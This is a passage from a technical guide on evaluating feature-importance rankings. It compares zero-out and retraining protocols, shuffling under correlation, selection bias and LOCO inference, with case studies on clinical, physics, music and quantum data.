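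All ten features ranged from 0 to 1. In one version they were independent, and in the other x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 examples. They then shuffled each feature in turn and ranked the features by the rise in error.

With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct order, including the five-way tie among x1 to x5. With the correlated pair, the linear models still gave the correct order, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, even though all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. More training data removed these errors when the correlation was weak, but only reduced them when it was strong.

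A simpler simulation explains the forests' error. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The training points lay along the diagonal, where both features are high or both are low. Shuffling x2 moves some points into the empty corners. There, each tree averages the targets of the training points in whichever of its regions extends into the corner, and those points can have very different values of x1 from the shuffled one. The prediction changes, so x2 appears to matter. The neural networks had a different problem. When a hundred were trained on data of this kind, their predictions varied much more from one network to another in the corners than along the diagonal.

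These simulations shuffled one feature at a time, whereas zero-out sets many features to a constant. The same reasoning applies because zeroing also breaks the relationship between kept and removed features. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a feature that is the logarithm of an image's size divided by its width times its length. Shuffling only that feature makes it inconsistent with the image's size, width and length. Setting it to its mean does the same, except in images where its value already equals the mean.

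For normally distributed features, we can calculate how unusual the altered inputs are. If x1 and x2 are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, x2 is typically about 0.44 away from 0.9·x1. When x1 = 2, setting x2 to zero puts it more than four times that far away. Across all examples, zeroing x2 makes the typical distance 2.1 times as large, and shuffling x2 makes it 3.1 times as large.

Zeroing one feature is thus milder than shuffling it, but zero-out removes many at once. The squares of an input's standardised values add up, on average, to the number of features. If we keep five of the 90 features in a dataset of songs, the average total falls from 90 to 5. The altered songs are far closer to the average song than real songs are. A smooth network may still behave sensibly near the average, so we have Hooker and Mentch's reason to expect an effect, but we can't assume it will be the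 same size. On ImageNet photographs, Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy differs with and without retraining.

### Shuffling within limits

One response is to alter features only in ways that preserve the relationships between them. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* gives the theoretical case for this. Scores from ordinary shuffling require the extra assumption that the shuffled inputs stay within the range of possible data, which is automatically true when the new values are drawn conditional on the other features.

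In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert each feature to a normal scale and predict it from the others. They then shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale. If the features depend on each other the way correlated normal variables do, the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones.

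Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test. Ordinary shuffling inflated the correlated pair's scores in the random forest, but in the neural network they stayed close to those for independent features. This differs from Hooker and Mentch's result, so over-ranking by neural networks may depend on how they are trained. With restricted shuffling, scores from the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the true values, while the forest's varied more.

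Those true values had also changed. When x1 and x2 become correlated, the correct restricted score for each falls from 0.167 to 0.033, because the score now counts only the information that the other features lack. The linear model had no extrapolation problem, yet its score for x1 also fell. Restricted shuffling therefore measures something closer to what retraining measures. A lower score after restriction doesn't by itself show that the original score was an extrapolation error.

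In a second test, on Boston house prices, extrapolation was clearly the problem. The model was a linear regression that included products of feature pairs. Ordinary shuffling of ZN, a measure of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model did far worse than a constant guess. Restricted shuffling reduced the increase to 0.72, but a second restricted method, based on knockoffs, still gave 54. The random forest was hardly affected this time. An analyst therefore can't predict the size of the problem from the kind of model alone, or from the label "restricted" alone.

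### What a score on an unfamiliar input means

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a more basic objection. People expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the model's output also depends on its random seed and its prior. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the prior is the set of tendencies the model has before it learns the task.

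Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the tester replaces it with a placeholder that never appears in the training data for this task. Every importance score compares the model's output for a word with its output for the placeholder. The training data never determined the output for the placeholder, so every score depends partly on an arbitrary number. Hase and colleagues apply the same argument to scores that evaluate explanations, which include zero-out curves.

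They also concede the best reply to it, which is that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", since the tester replaced the features and the output changed. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

The reply is enough for a hospital whose software fills in missing values with averages, because the cause of the errors doesn't matter there. The objection is stronger against a claim that the curve shows the network has learned to rely on blood pressure, because training on the same data with another random seed might give a different curve. To address the objection, Hase and colleagues train on masked inputs, but this changes the model being studied.

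They also measured how much the choice of replacement matters for text. They trained ten models per condition, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of removing them. On movie-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder did. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method. Realistic replacements are therefore not always the least disruptive, perhaps because a plausible new word can change what a sentence means.

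### Checks that reveal trouble

The test should use at least two replacement values, such as the mean and averaged random draws, because the choice can reverse the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored three attribution methods on handwritten digits by removing the top-ranked pixels first. Layer-wise relevance propagation came last when they replaced the pixels with random noise, but first when they blurred them. Blücher and colleagues found a similar reversal in keep order. Integrated gradients ranked last of three methods when they filled gaps from training images, and first when they used an image generator.

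If the order changes, the write-up should give each result. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings, which makes it harder to pick a setting that favors a particular method. The average can still be inconclusive. In their results, the top two methods scored 0.29 and 0.31 on a scale where lower is better, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31. Someone also has to decide which settings are reasonable.

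The next step is to train several networks that differ only in their seed, apply the same ranking to all of them, and compare how much their results vary at small N with how much they vary when all the features are present. If the networks agree on complete inputs but differ widely at N = 5, they are probably responding to unfamiliar inputs, although they may also have learned to use redundant features differently. This comparison doesn't test whether the ranking itself is stable. Chang and colleagues checked that separately by running their method with five seeds, and they got similar results each time.

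The random rankings also serve as a check on the test itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out the regions of photographs that four explanations, one of them random, ranked as most important. For a standard image network, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. The same test separated them for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out.

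Finally, it helps to check N = 0, where mean replacement makes every test example the same input, so the network makes the same prediction for all of them. Ideally this prediction would be close to the overall average, but Jain and colleagues found that blacking out a random half of each photograph was enough to push predictions toward a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and crossword puzzles. If a network is biased this way, its top-N curve starts from an arbitrary point.

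The loss can reveal this problem, but the AUROC cannot, because the AUROC is 0.5 for any constant prediction. In the PhysioNet data, 13.9% of patients died, so predicting that risk for everyone gives a cross-entropy of 0.40. If the network instead outputs a 50% risk for the all-zero patient, the loss is 0.69. A gap between these losses does not prove that the network is extrapolating badly, since even a perfect model of x² for a standardized x predicts 0 at the mean, while the average target is 1. Averaged random draws help to interpret the gap because at N = 0 they give the network's average predicted risk. If their loss is near 0.40 and the loss with zeros is much higher, the replacement value is distorting the start of the curve.

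## How to run the retrain protocol

The retrain protocol uses the same data and rankings as zero-out, but it trains a new network for every point on the curve.

1. Set one fold aside for testing and standardise the data as for zero-out. Hold back part of the other folds as validation data, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.
2. Rank the features using only the training data. If the ranking method explains a trained network, train that network on the same data.
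3. Choose a value of N and delete every column outside the top N from the training, validation and test data.
4. Give a network of the same architecture fresh random weights and train it on the reduced data.
5. Record its test performance.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with several random seeds and average the results.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other values of N, then for each competing ranking and several random rankings.
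8. Start again from step 1 with the next fold, and rank the features afresh.

Each retrained network has to start from fresh weights because the old ones still reflect what the first network learned from the removed features. The two ends of the curve take little compute, because N = 0 needs only a constant prediction and one network trained on all the features works for every ranking.

### Dropping columns or filling them

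With a global ranking, the analyst can delete the unwanted columns or fill them with a constant. In a standard network, filling them with zeros is almost the same as deleting them, because a column of zeros adds nothing to the next layer and its weights receive no training signal. The starting weights can still differ, because common schemes draw them at a scale proportional to 1/√(number of inputs). If we keep one of 90 song features and fill the rest with zeros, the signal from that feature starts about 9.5 times weaker than in a network built for one input. This can slow training and lower the left end of the curve. Chang and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network and should remove most of this difference.

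A third option is to shuffle the unwanted columns and then retrain. Hooker and Mentch note that this keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the full and reduced models easier to compare statistically. One shuffled column does little harm, but on a top-N curve most of the columns may be noise. Suppose a linear regression without an intercept has 100 training examples and 50 normally distributed features, and we keep five. If we delete the other 45, the expected test error is 1 + 5/94, or about 1.05, times the error with the best possible weights. If we shuffle them instead, it is 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02, times that error.

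The full model also has 50 columns, so its factor is 2.02 too. Shuffling therefore applies the same overfitting penalty at every N, while deletion gives small feature sets an advantage. A clinic that will collect only five measurements would actually get that advantage, so deletion suits decisions about what to measure.

Removing a measurement should also remove its missing-value marker, because whether staff took a reading may itself help to predict death. When each input has its own ranking, the gaps left by removed features must be filled, which causes a separate problem if the pattern of gaps reveals the label.

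### Hyperparameters at small N

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Hooker and colleagues tuned them once for each image dataset and reused them for every altered version. This treats all the rankings alike and saves a lot of computing, but some settings distort the curve at small N.

Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training to reduce overfitting, is an example. Chang and colleagues' PhysioNet network applied it to the inputs at a rate of 30%. With 37 measurements, the network still receives most of the patient's data. At the same rate, the only measurement is zeroed 30% of the time when N = 1, both are zeroed 9% of the time when N = 2, and all five are zeroed only 0.2% of the time when N = 5. The setting would therefore lower the left end of every curve.

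A penalty on squared weights has a similar effect when features are redundant. In the earlier three-feature example, the full model gives x1 and x2 a weight of 1 each, so the squares add up to 2. A model retrained without x2 needs a weight of 1.9 on x1, whose square is 3.61. The same penalty strength therefore adds more to the retrained model's loss and shrinks its weights further from their best values.

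Reused settings can also cause overfitting. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated targets made of products of independent features, so no feature was predictive by itself. They then trained models on one feature at a time and compared each with a constant guess. The true scores were all zero, so they measured error by summing the absolute values of the estimated scores and dividing by the target's variance. This error averaged 0.07 and 0.32 for two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many other tables and need no tuning for a new one. It averaged between 1.7 and 6.5 for three kinds of boosted trees, which reused settings chosen on all the features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that separate tuning or early stopping might have narrowed this gap. A single-feature refit is the N = 1 point of a retrain curve, so reused settings can make a feature look worse there than no feature at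 all.

Retuning at every N avoids these problems but takes much more compute. The search must use only validation data, and every ranking should get the same number of attempts. If the search also changes the number of layers or units, the curve no longer describes a single architecture. A reasonable compromise is to keep the architecture fixed, stop training when the validation loss stops improving, and retune the other settings at two or three small values of N to see whether the curve changes. Poor settings usually hurt all the rankings at a given N, so the order of the rankings is more trustworthy than the shape of any one curve.

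### How many seeds

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds will usually get different scores. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting and averaged their accuracy. Whether five is enough depends on how far apart the rankings' scores are. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. With k seeds per ranking, the difference between two rankings has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/k), which is 0.0063 for five seeds. A gap of 0.01 would then be less than two standard errors, and it would take eight seeds per ranking to make it two standard errors.

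It is best to estimate the standard deviation at a small N, where results may vary more than with all the features. Reporting the best seed instead of the average raises the curve most where training is least reliable. More seeds cannot replace more folds, because fifty seeds on one fold give a precise answer only for that fold's test patients.

### Ranking on data that include the test set

The experiment is easiest to ruin at step 2. If a researcher ranks the features once on the whole dataset and uses cross-validation only for the retraining, the test outcomes help to choose the features, which inflates the results. This error, called selection bias, is easy to miss because no network is tested on examples it was trained on.

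Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, gave the classic demonstration of selection bias. They used 62 colon samples, 40 from tumors and 22 from normal tissue, each with activity measurements for 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels, so that no gene could really help predict them, and selected genes by recursive feature elimination. When they selected genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the classifier, the average error over 20 shuffles was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, compared with 35% for calling every sample a tumor.

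The bias was smaller with the real labels, but still large enough to mislead. Ambroise and McLachlan built a linear classifier by adding one gene at a time. On the colon data, the uncorrected error was 6.5% with three genes, while the corrected error was about 15% with more than seven. On the leukemia data, the uncorrected error was zero with three genes and the corrected error was about 5%. They also checked the correction by splitting the colon samples in half 50 times, selecting genes on one half and testing on the other. The average test error was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. Ten-fold cross-validation with selection inside each fold gave estimates close to the average test error.

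Selection bias can also change which ranking scores best. Guyon and colleagues concluded that their ranking was better than two others on the colon data. *Recursive gene selection based on maximum margin criterion* found that Guyon's ranking did worse than one of those two, which scores genes one at a time. The paper lists several possible reasons, including the choice of classifier and the fact that Guyon and colleagues left gene selection out of their cross-validation. A method that searches through combinations of genes has more opportunities to match the test outcomes by chance, so the bias may favor it over a simpler method.

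*Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes the correct procedure. In each of ten rounds, it leaves out a different tenth of the samples, ranks the genes on the rest, and predicts the left-out samples using preset numbers of top-ranked genes. It then averages the errors for each number of genes over the ten rounds. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that the lists from different rounds may have only a few genes in common. The averaged curve therefore scores the method that produced the lists. Testing one particular list made from all the data requires new data.

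*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder form of the bias, in which researchers rank genes on the training samples but use the test samples to pick the best-performing subset. Reporting the highest test accuracy on a top-N curve is the same mistake. The researcher should choose N on validation data and then read the test performance at that N.

### Counting the cost

The number of networks to train is

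rankings × values of N × seeds × folds.

With one seed, nine rankings, ten values of N and five folds require 450 trainings, compared with five for zero-out. Using five seeds raises the total to 2,250. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned their boosted trees by trying ten combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation, which takes 50 fits. Retuning this way before each of the 450 single-seed trainings would bring the total to 22,950.

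Chang and colleagues left their largest dataset (515,345 songs) out of the retrain comparison because training took too long. Hooker and colleagues used 18 rankings, five fractions of pixels, two orders of removal and three datasets, which produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 trainings.

Two rankings with the same top five features can share the result at N = 5, because the order within the top N doesn't affect a retrained network. Tabular foundation models can be "retrained" without updating their weights, because they take labeled examples as part of their input. The researcher supplies the same examples with fewer columns. This still took enough computation that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen limited themselves to 50 repetitions per scenario and skipped some scores for the larger feature sets.

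### The retrained network is a different network

A high retrain curve does not show that the original network used the top N features, since the retrained network may rely on a duplicate feature that the original ignored. Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their benchmark because they considered it potentially misleading.

Hooker and colleagues accept that they are testing a different model, but argue that the results are still evidence about the original. If removing features lowers the retrained network's accuracy, those features were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy stays the same, either the features were of no use to the model or other features carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in several stages, because accuracy should drop sharply when the last feature in a redundant group is removed.

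A simulation by Hooker and colleagues shows that the original model's accuracy can fall even when the removed features carry no signal. They created 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and added a shared source of noise to all 16. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly makes a bad ranking look good.

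The shared noise suggests instead that the original model does depend on the 12 features, because least squares can give them weights that cancel the noise in the other four. The retrained model can do without them because the four informative features can cancel most of the noise among themselves. The quick fall in accuracy is therefore the right result for someone who wants to know how the original model works, while retraining correctly tests whether a linear model needs those 12 features.

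Sparse models, such as the LASSO, give many features a weight of exactly zero. Hooker and colleagues advise masking those features in the data before any retraining. Otherwise, when the test removes a feature that the LASSO used, the new model can rely on a correlated feature that the LASSO gave zero weight. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct ranking looks wrong. In keep order, the mask stops a ranking from getting credit for features the original model never used. Masking helps only when it is clear which features the model ignores, which is not the case for a network with small weights on every input.

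### Refitting as a definition of importance

Statisticians use refitting to define importance as well as to test rankings. In leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, the analyst trains two models on half of the data, one with all the features and one without feature j. For each example in the other half, the analyst calculates

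Δⱼ = |y − μ₋ⱼ(x)| − |y − μ(x)|

where μ is the full model's prediction and μ₋ⱼ is the prediction without feature j. The average of Δⱼ is the increase in error from losing the feature. With n examples in total, its approximate 95% confidence interval is

average ± 1.96 · s/√(n/2)

where s is the standard deviation of Δⱼ in the second half. Lei and colleagues also suggest using the median, which is less sensitive to extreme errors, with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test. When testing several features, they divide the permitted error rate by the number of features.

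They tried this on 200 examples with 500 features, of which five affected the target. A LASSO fitted to the first half selected 17 features, including all five. For each of the 17, they refitted the LASSO without it, choosing the penalty again each time. They set each interval's confidence level at 99.4% so that all 17 would hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and the other 12 were around zero.

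These intervals describe the two particular models that were trained, so a tiny p-value can have little to do with the feature. *xplainfi* includes an example with 5,000 simulated rows, in which the target is 2·x1 + x3 plus noise. The feature x2 is correlated with x1 but adds nothing to it, and x4 is irrelevant. With a random forest, the LOCO scores were 0.753 for x1, 0.498 for x3, 0.002 for x2 and 0.004 for x4. Yet the corrected p-values for x2 and x4 were about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻³³. The likely cause is a default setting. At each split, the forest software considers the square root of the number of features, rounded down, which is two when there are four features but only one when there are three. Removing any feature would then make the forest worse. The same could happen at any point on a retrain curve where a default depends on the number of columns.

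All four scores in this example also lie below their confidence intervals. The score for x1 is 0.753, but its interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29. The Wilcoxon test assumes the differences are symmetric around their median, but errors of this kind are often skewed.

An interval that reflects retraining on different data requires repeated splits. Their training sets overlap, so the ordinary standard error is too small. Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces the factor 1/k in the variance of the average, where k is the number of splits, with 1/k + (test size/training size). For five folds, this raises the factor from 0.20 to 0.45 and makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. *xplainfi* offers the correction for LOCO, with the caution that researchers have mainly evaluated it for shuffling-based scores.

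*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson et al., 2020) defines the importance of a group of features, independently of any particular model, as the performance of the best possible prediction from all the features minus the performance of the best possible prediction without the group. If the group is every feature outside the top N, its importance is how much an ideal retrain curve still rises after N. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) restates the 2020 paper's main result for single features: under suitable conditions, the estimate is approximately normal around the true value in large samples. If the models are flexible enough to come close to the best possible prediction, the same approach could give a confidence interval for each point of a top-N curve, and the interval would describe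 the data rather than one architecture.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for ideal models under squared error or cross-entropy, a LOCO score above zero means the feature contains information about the target that the other features do not. Under squared error, a score of zero does not prove that the feature lacks such information, because a feature that affects only the target's spread, and not its average, leaves the best prediction unchanged.

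Real models add a bias to the score. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that, for linear models and a useless feature, this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If one of ten normally distributed features is useless and the noise has a variance of 1, a regression without an intercept gives that feature an expected score of −0.012 with 100 training examples and −0.001 with 1,000. The score is negative because the full model has one more weight to estimate.

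*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes LOCO-MP, a newer method that avoids refitting. LOCO-MP trains many small models on random subsets of the examples and features. To predict without feature j, it averages the predictions of the models trained without that feature. If each model uses ten of 50 features, 80% of the models are available for this average. But a top-N curve requires models trained only on top-N features, and for N = 20 about one model in 55,000 qualifies.

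## Both protocols on the same rankings: clinical, physics, news and music data

Chang and colleagues introduced the names zero-out and retrain when testing their own ranking method, Dropout Feature Ranking. In the earlier version of their paper, they ran both protocols on the PhysioNet patients. A March 2018 revision added four datasets, from hospital records, particle physics, online news and music.

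### Learning which inputs a network can spare

Dropout Feature Ranking starts from a trained network and leaves its weights alone. It gives each input its own drop probability, which starts at 0.5. For every training example, the method draws a 0 or a 1 for each feature, multiplies the features by these numbers, and runs the result through the network. It then adjusts the drop probabilities to reduce the loss

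L = −(1/M) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ ⊙ zᵢ)) + (λ/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

where M is the number of examples in a batch, zᵢⱼ is 1 if example i keeps feature j and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The first term is the network's cross-entropy on the masked examples. The second is λ times the average number of features kept, so λ acts as a price per feature. The feature with the lowest drop probability at the end of training ranks first.

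A draw can only jump between 0 and 1, so it is hard to work out how a small change in a probability would affect the loss. Chang and colleagues therefore replace the draws during training with numbers between 0 and 1 that change smoothly with the probability, a technique called concrete relaxation. They choose λ by cross-validation and find that the best value for ranking features is usually higher than the best one for accuracy.

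They compared the method with eight other rankings:

- a marginal ranking, which scores each feature on its own;
- the LASSO and the elastic net, which rank features by the order in which their weights reach zero as the penalty grows;
- a random forest, which ranks features by how much they help its trees to separate the outcomes;
- Deep Feature Selection, which adds a layer with one penalized weight per input to a neural network and ranks features by the size of those weights;
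- two heuristics that set one feature at a time to its mean, or shuffle it, and rank features by the rise in training loss;
- a random ranking.

Deep Feature Selection was at a disadvantage here. Chang and colleagues say it should rank features as the LASSO does, by the order in which their weights reach zero. That would have required hundreds of penalty settings, so they used the weights from a single setting.

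They also objected that its weights can grow without limit, which lets the extra layer amplify an input as well as remove it. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) attach the same kind of layer to a network with frozen weights, as in Dropout Feature Ranking, and treat amplification as a benefit because it can improve predictions. On simulated data with 30 informative features out of 100, about 91% of the layer's top 30 were informative, compared with 96% to 99% for five standard attribution methods.

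### Why zero-out favors this method

If every drop probability has reached 0 or 1, the first term of the loss is exactly the zero-out loss for the kept features, measured on the data used for ranking, and the second term is λN. Dropout Feature Ranking therefore seeks the set of features that minimizes the zero-out loss plus λ per feature. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding by Chang and colleagues, but it affects how much we can learn about their method from a good zero-out curve.

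The earlier three-feature example shows the effect if we use squared error instead of cross-entropy. The best zero-out errors are 0 with three features, 0.64 with two, 1.64 with one and 4.44 with none. If the per-feature penalty λ is below 0.64, the method keeps all three features. Between 0.64 and 1 it drops x3, between 1 and 2.8 it also drops either x1 or x2, and above 2.8 it drops all three. No value of λ makes it select x1 and x3, the pair that a retrained model would need.

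Retraining is therefore the more independent test of this ranking, since the method may lead under zero-out only because it minimized what that test measures. A lead under retraining means that new networks could learn more from the method's features.

The method drops each feature independently, so the average loss is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. There is therefore always a best solution in which every probability is 0 or 1, which only divides the features into two groups. The finer order must come from probabilities that are still between 0 and 1 when training stops, or from the smoothing. Chang and colleagues' simulations suggest that this order is still informative.

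### What the simulations add

In the earlier simulation where features acted in pairs, Dropout Feature Ranking scored 0.909 and the LASSO scored −0.07. The marginal ranking and the elastic net also did much worse than Dropout Feature Ranking, as expected of methods that consider features one at a time or add up their effects. The random forest had trouble ordering the most important interacting features correctly.

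The earlier version of the paper used a simpler simulation with 100 features, 60 of them noise. The target y was either −1 or 1, and informative feature d was normally distributed with mean 0.01·d·y and variance 1, for d from 1 to 40. The class means therefore differed by 0.8 standard deviations for the strongest feature and by 0.02 for the weakest. Chang and colleagues varied the dataset size from 20 to 3,000 examples and drew five datasets of each size.

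Dropout Feature Ranking and the random forest performed best, with about equal results. The two heuristics that score one feature at a time did worse, especially on small datasets, and the LASSO, elastic net and Deep Feature Selection did much worse. The LASSO and Deep Feature Selection also did poorly when Chang and colleagues raised the correlation between informative features in steps up to 0.9, because both tend to arbitrarily pick one feature from a correlated group.

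No method could have recovered the full order, because with 900 training examples, chance typically shifts the difference between the class averages by about 0.07 standard deviations, more than the true difference for the three weakest features.

The random forest ranked features well even though its predictions were the least accurate at every dataset size. A good ranking therefore does not have to come from the most accurate model, and testing a ranking on a different kind of model can be fairer than testing it on the model that produced it.

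### Five real datasets

The table lists the datasets and the significant leads on the top-N curves that Chang and colleagues describe for their method.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Protocols | Significant lead for Dropout Feature Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support2 | outcomes of seriously ill hospital patients | both | none singled out |
| MiniBooNE | the type of particle event in a neutrino detector | both | top 5 features |
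| Online News | the popularity of news articles | both | none singled out |
| YearPredictionMSD | a song's release year | zero-out only | top 20 features |
| PhysioNet | death in hospital | both | over the random forest, at N = 1 under both protocols and N = 10 under zero-out |

The YearPredictionMSD result is the weakest evidence for the method. Chang and colleagues did not retrain on this dataset, so the lead comes entirely from the zero-out test, which resembles the method's own loss. The result does show that the method works as an optimizer on a network with 90 inputs, which is useful for explaining that particular network.

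Anyone repeating the study should also check the number of features. The paper gives both 47 and 42 for Support2, and both 61 and 59 for Online News.

With only one or two features kept, a rival method sometimes did better. Chang and colleagues consider this reasonable because their method doesn't greedily add the best single feature at each step. It may give up some performance at small N to gain more from a larger combination of features.

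Suppose we add a third feature that weakly predicts the target to the example of two binary features that determine the target only in combination. The third feature is the best choice at N = 1, and the other two are the best choice at N = 2. A single ranking cannot be best at both points, so curves that cross do not necessarily mean that either ranking is faulty.

This explanation is plausible, but poor results at small N can still matter. A clinic that can afford only two tests needs the best pair, and a ranking that does well only with ten tests doesn't help it.

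### PhysioNet under both protocols

The PhysioNet comparison is the most detailed. It used a recurrent network, which read each patient's 48 hours of data in sequence. Chang and colleagues randomly split the 4,000 patients 40 times, each time using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

The performance measure is the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of patients predicted to die who did, and recall is the share of deaths that the model predicted. Random guessing scores about 0.14, the share of patients who died. With all the features, the recurrent network scored 0.448, a support vector machine with curved boundaries 0.428, a random forest 0.415 and a linear support vector machine 0.317.

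Chang and colleagues then drew top-N curves for four rankings: their own, the random forest's, one from zeroing one feature at a time, and a random one. They retrained all four kinds of model on each set of features, and also ran zero-out on the recurrent network. To avoid overfitting when retraining the recurrent network, they shrank its hidden layer in proportion to the number of inputs, with a minimum of five units. At N = 5, a layer that started with 64 units would have about nine. A drop in the retrain curve could therefore reflect the smaller network as well as the missing features.

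The two protocols gave similar results, so Chang and colleagues moved the zero-out curves to an appendix. They showed the retrained version because the other models in the comparison had to be retrained anyway.

Dropout Feature Ranking and the random forest have the same top two measurements, but Dropout Feature Ranking puts the coma scale first and the forest puts urine output first. At N = 1, the coma scale gave significantly better predictions than urine output in all four kinds of retrained model, including the random forest itself. This is the best evidence for Dropout Feature Ranking in the study because it doesn't depend on zero-out or on a neural network. At N = 2, both rankings keep the same features, so the difference must disappear.

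The two lists share seven of their top ten measurements. The forest's other three are all blood pressure readings, giving it five in total. Dropout Feature Ranking has two pressure readings, and its other three measurements are blood urea nitrogen, mechanical ventilation and lactate. Overlapping readings should lower the score of the forest's list most under retraining, because a new model can reconstruct one pressure from another. But at N = 10 the gap between the lists was significant only under zero-out. This may be because zero-out favors Dropout Feature Ranking, although a single significant point is weak evidence for that.

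Over the rest of the range, the forest's ranking did slightly better in random forests, Dropout Feature Ranking did slightly better in recurrent networks and linear support vector machines, and the two were about equal in the remaining model.

The significance tests also overstate the evidence for a difference, because they treat the 40 splits as independent even though the same patients appear in many of them. Nadeau and Bengio's correction would make the standard error of an average difference about 2.4 times as large for splits of this size.

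### What a zero means in the PhysioNet records

The missing-value markers in these records are a problem for zero-out, because a marker of 0 means "measured". At N = 5, zeroing both the values and the markers would make up to 1,536 missing readings per patient (32 measurements in each of 48 hours) look like measured values of 0.

Zeroing would affect rarely recorded tests most. Staff recorded lactate about a twentieth as often as heart rate, so its missing-value marker is 1 in most hours, and zeroing the marker would change most of that column. Lactate still ranked seventh, perhaps partly because its marker helps predict death.

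Chang and colleagues do not say how they handled the markers in zero-out. If they zeroed only the values, the network's input would still show when staff had measured the removed features, and the curve would overstate how well the top N perform alone. It would be better to set the value to its missing-data fill and the marker to 1, because that combination occurs in the training data. They did combine the scores of each measurement's two columns for the random forest's ranking.

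The paper also describes filling missing values with zero before standardizing. If the steps were done in that order, missing values were no longer zero when they reached the network. For example, if half of all heart rates were missing and the rest averaged 90, the column's mean would be 45, and zero-out would in effect insert a heart rate of 45.

These problems affect zero-out but not retraining, as long as retraining drops both columns. The similar results suggest that the problems did not change the order of the rankings much. The network may also have tolerated zeros unusually well, because its training data contained many and its input dropout added more.

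### A network that fails without its full set of inputs

Zero-out and retraining gave very different results in a study of quantum measurements. In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize entanglement, a link between particles that can't be captured by describing each particle separately. For a pair of quantum bits, the input was a list of 16 numbers, each the average result of one measurement setting. One of these numbers is always 1, so it carries no information. The researchers ranked the settings by their average absolute Shapley values to find out how few an experimenter needs.

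Masking settings in the trained network reduced accuracy on pure states, the simplest kind of quantum state, almost to chance after the first few removals. Training a new network for each set instead kept accuracy high until about four settings were left. With a ranking averaged over ten networks, accuracy stayed high until three were left.

García-Velo and colleagues conclude that masking is not a viable way to assess the importance of measurements. They are right for an experimenter choosing what to measure, but the collapse may still reflect something true about the trained network, which had learned to use many settings together. The collapse also has a physical cause. The squares of the 16 numbers add up to 4 for every pure state of two quantum bits, so replacing any nonzero value with zero produces a list that no pure state could generate. Unlike the PhysioNet network, which was trained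 on data with many missing readings, this one was trained only on complete states.

Retraining also showed a weakness in the Shapley rankings. According to theory, three particular settings are enough to classify these pure states perfectly, and a network retrained on them kept its high accuracy, but the rankings did not identify this set. With pure states of three quantum bits, removing settings in order of importance was hardly better than removing them at random, because so many settings carry the same information.

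Mixed states, which are statistical mixtures of pure ones, have less redundancy. The same groups of settings mattered across different networks, and the ranking clearly beat a random order. The top nine settings gave 90% accuracy for two quantum bits.

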